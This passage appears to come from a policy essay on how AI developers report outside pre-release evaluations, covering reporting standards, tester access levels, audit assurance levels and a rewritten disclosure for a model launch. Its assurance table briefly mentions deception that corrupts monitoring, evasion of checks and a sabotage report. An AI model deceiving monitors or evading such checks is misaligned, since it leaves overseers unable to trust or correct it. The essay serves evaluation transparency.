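- how the company or tester arranged the work, and who paid
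- who reviewed the report, and how readers can ask for corrections

A card should also give reasons for the choices made and state the assumptions and limitations. A mention that followed this model would disclose, for example, that METR worked unpaid and whether METR or the company proposed the test.

Staufer and colleagues also want reports to state when their findings expire, for instance after substantial further training. OpenAI improved o1 after outsiders had tested it, so a warning such as "these results may not apply to versions with better tool use" would have been useful to readers.

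The paper acknowledges that fuller reporting takes time from testers who are already short of it, and that readers can't easily verify what a card discloses. The first problem is smaller for a brief mention, since a tester already knows when it tested, what access it had and the terms of its agreement.

STREAM is more technical. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. Several of them would improve a mention of any outside test. A report should state:

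- whether the tested version was identical to the released one and, for full marks, how their abilities differed if it was not
- which safeguards were active, and whether the testers tried to get around them
- which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether the testers chose these in advance
- how long the company had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about them

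If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about it. This would especially suit government tests, where officials have good reasons to keep methods secret.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria it counted, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were partly met by at least one, and 7 were met by none. In particular, no report specified what evidence would have shown its conclusions about the model's abilities to be wrong. Readers need this information when they see a result described as "consistent" with a company's view, because the result supports that view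 only if the test could have contradicted it.

A missing detail can also hide a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using an easier format with one correct choice per question. The equal scores suggest no progress, but when SecureBio, which created the test, required models to pick every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but not how it might affect the comparison.

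STREAM grades only how well a developer reports a test, so a perfect description of a badly designed test could get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM also requires the information to be in the model's report, which doesn't help people who read only the announcement.

### Grading the access and the assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them and how long they have:

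| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, answers and written reasoning; versions without safeguards | Basic facts about training, safeguards and the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also some training of the model, and a view of how its safety filters respond | Also detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
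| AL3 | Also full access to its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

By this standard, many launch tests do not reach even the lowest level. METR could read Mythos 5.1's reasoning, but it had only 10 business days, half the minimum for AL1. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may offer more on one dimension than another, and a single label could hide the weakest dimension. A company should therefore give the number of days as well as any level it claims.

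Brundage and colleagues use AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit of a company justifies.

| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
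| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months checking internal records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the whole company for years, with full access to its models | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Check continuously for active deception, including in the computing hardware | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

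According to the January 2026 paper, auditors could then provide only AAL-1. The paper counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's autumn work inside Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as interviews with staff, but addressed only one question about the company.

Under this scheme, an audit report would state its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and any reservations. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for AAL-1 that mentions, in a single sentence, a three-week test, API access and a lack of evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

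The labels could cause their own misunderstandings. "AI Assurance Level 1" might sound like a certificate, or even the top grade, to someone who does not know that the scale goes up to 4. The research on "breakthrough" drugs suggests this is a real danger. Companies could reduce it by using the words "limited assurance" and naming something important that the audit could not detect. Brundage and colleagues themselves note that Level 1 work would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

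Their most useful idea for launch announcements may be that a company could publish a summary of an audit together with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. METR already approves the text that Anthropic prints under METR's name. If METR had also reviewed Anthropic's own sentences about METR for approval, it would probably have noticed that the above-trend result was missing.

### One mention, rewritten

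In the executive summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that METR's findings were "consistent with this assessment," meaning its own view that the model was well below its human researchers and in line with current trends. A version that addressed the six questions might read:

> METR tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.1 through our API for 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible, to judge whether it could fully automate or drastically speed up AI research. METR tentatively concluded that the model could not, based mainly on past trends and information we supplied, but saw signs of above-trend progress on one task. METR did not check our safety thresholds. We could edit METR's summary, subject to its approval, and our own conclusion did not depend on METR's work.

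If METR had the same version that Anthropic released, Anthropic could have written "the final version," which is shorter and more reassuring. In the last clause, Anthropic only partly answers whether the result could have changed the launch, because it does not specify what result would have delayed the release.

The longer version has drawbacks. It takes more than 80 words, so a company with five outside testers, as OpenAI had for GPT-5.6, would need about 400. METR would have to check the wording in the busy days before a launch. Journalists might quote "above-trend progress" without the rest. Anthropic could also look worse than a competitor that had the same power to edit but didn't disclose it, which is a good argument for all companies to adopt the same standard.

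In return, readers would learn that nobody at METR had checked the threshold, and that much of the evidence came from Anthropic. They could compare the 10 days with the time other testers had. METR's tentative agreement would also be more believable if it appeared alongside a finding unfavorable to the company.

An announcement has less room, but one sentence could prevent the worst misunderstanding: "METR tested the model for 10 business days and tentatively concluded that it could not fully automate AI research, but did not check our safety thresholds or approve the release." Some evidence suggests that a caveat this short can help. In the drug trial, brief explanations of what approval leaves uncertain helped people make better choices. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, explanations that only gave the facts worked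 as well as those that told people what to do.
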